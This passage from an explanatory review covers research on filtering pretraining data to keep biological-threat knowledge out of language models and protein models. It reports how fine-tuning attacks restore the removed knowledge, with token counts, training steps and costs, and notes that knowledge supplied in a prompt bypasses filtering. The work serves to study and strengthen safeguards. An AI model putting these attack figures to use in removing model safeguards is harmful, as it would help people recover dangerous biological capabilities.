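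O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They removed documents related to biological threats, using publicly available test material as a stand-in for dangerous information. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by discarding any that contained several terms from a blocklist. A weaker version used a second program to keep some harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

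They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models given existing safeguards afterwards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful subjects. This difference supports the idea that filtering leaves little hidden knowledge to revive.

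The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the relevant text with the questions. Filtering appears to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive language, which a model can learn from many kinds of text.

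O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much, since an attacker who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data might be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests, which include the material for their own attack, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Rosati and colleagues later found that a model with the stronger filter passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 training steps at their highest learning rate. At a third of that rate, it reached only 48% after 510 steps. Filtering looks much weaker here than in the original study, but the results are hard to compare because O'Brien and colleagues used versions of the test that reduce shortcuts. They had found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test. Some of the improvement in the later experiment may therefore be skill at taking the test. At the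 highest learning rate, the filtered model also took about twice as many steps to reach 60% as models with any of the other nine defences, though most of those defences protected a different model.

A filter that removes whole documents misses dangerous passages in documents that are otherwise harmless. The early language model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

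The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent was 1/30 of the computing. An attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the medical knowledge as to restore it in a model whose developers had tried to remove it after training.

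Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training models against medical knowledge during pretraining. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. For models with about a billion parameters, they measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the protected model level with an unfiltered one:

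| Protection | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering and suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

With suppression, the attack took about 20 times as long as with document filtering alone, up from three times in their smallest model. If the trend continues, suppression could be valuable for much larger models, but they tested only one subject and four sizes. They also call the absolute amounts of training text small. Even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token, an Nvidia H100 would take less than a minute to train on that much text, not counting the search for good settings.

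These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did, which doesn't mean it could answer medical questions equally well. When they tested it on medical questions after a longer attack, the suppressed model still scored lower than the model with document filtering alone.

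Filtering has also been easy to reverse in models that learn patterns in protein sequences. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of such models, which made them worse at tasks involving viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker wouldn't face the data costs that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would be an obstacle.

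The main difference between leaving out knowledge and leaving out a key is that an attacker can often find the missing knowledge in published work and teach it to the model, but can't look up a random 256-bit key. Filtering therefore makes a harmful model harder to produce, but not impossible.

Developers may still want a complete version of the model for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small group of parameters, which the developer can remove before release. A key is easy to protect because it can be kept separate, and this technique makes the dangerous knowledge partly separable too. The developer could publish the reduced model and keep the complete one on its own servers, where access controls and erasing hardware could still protect it.
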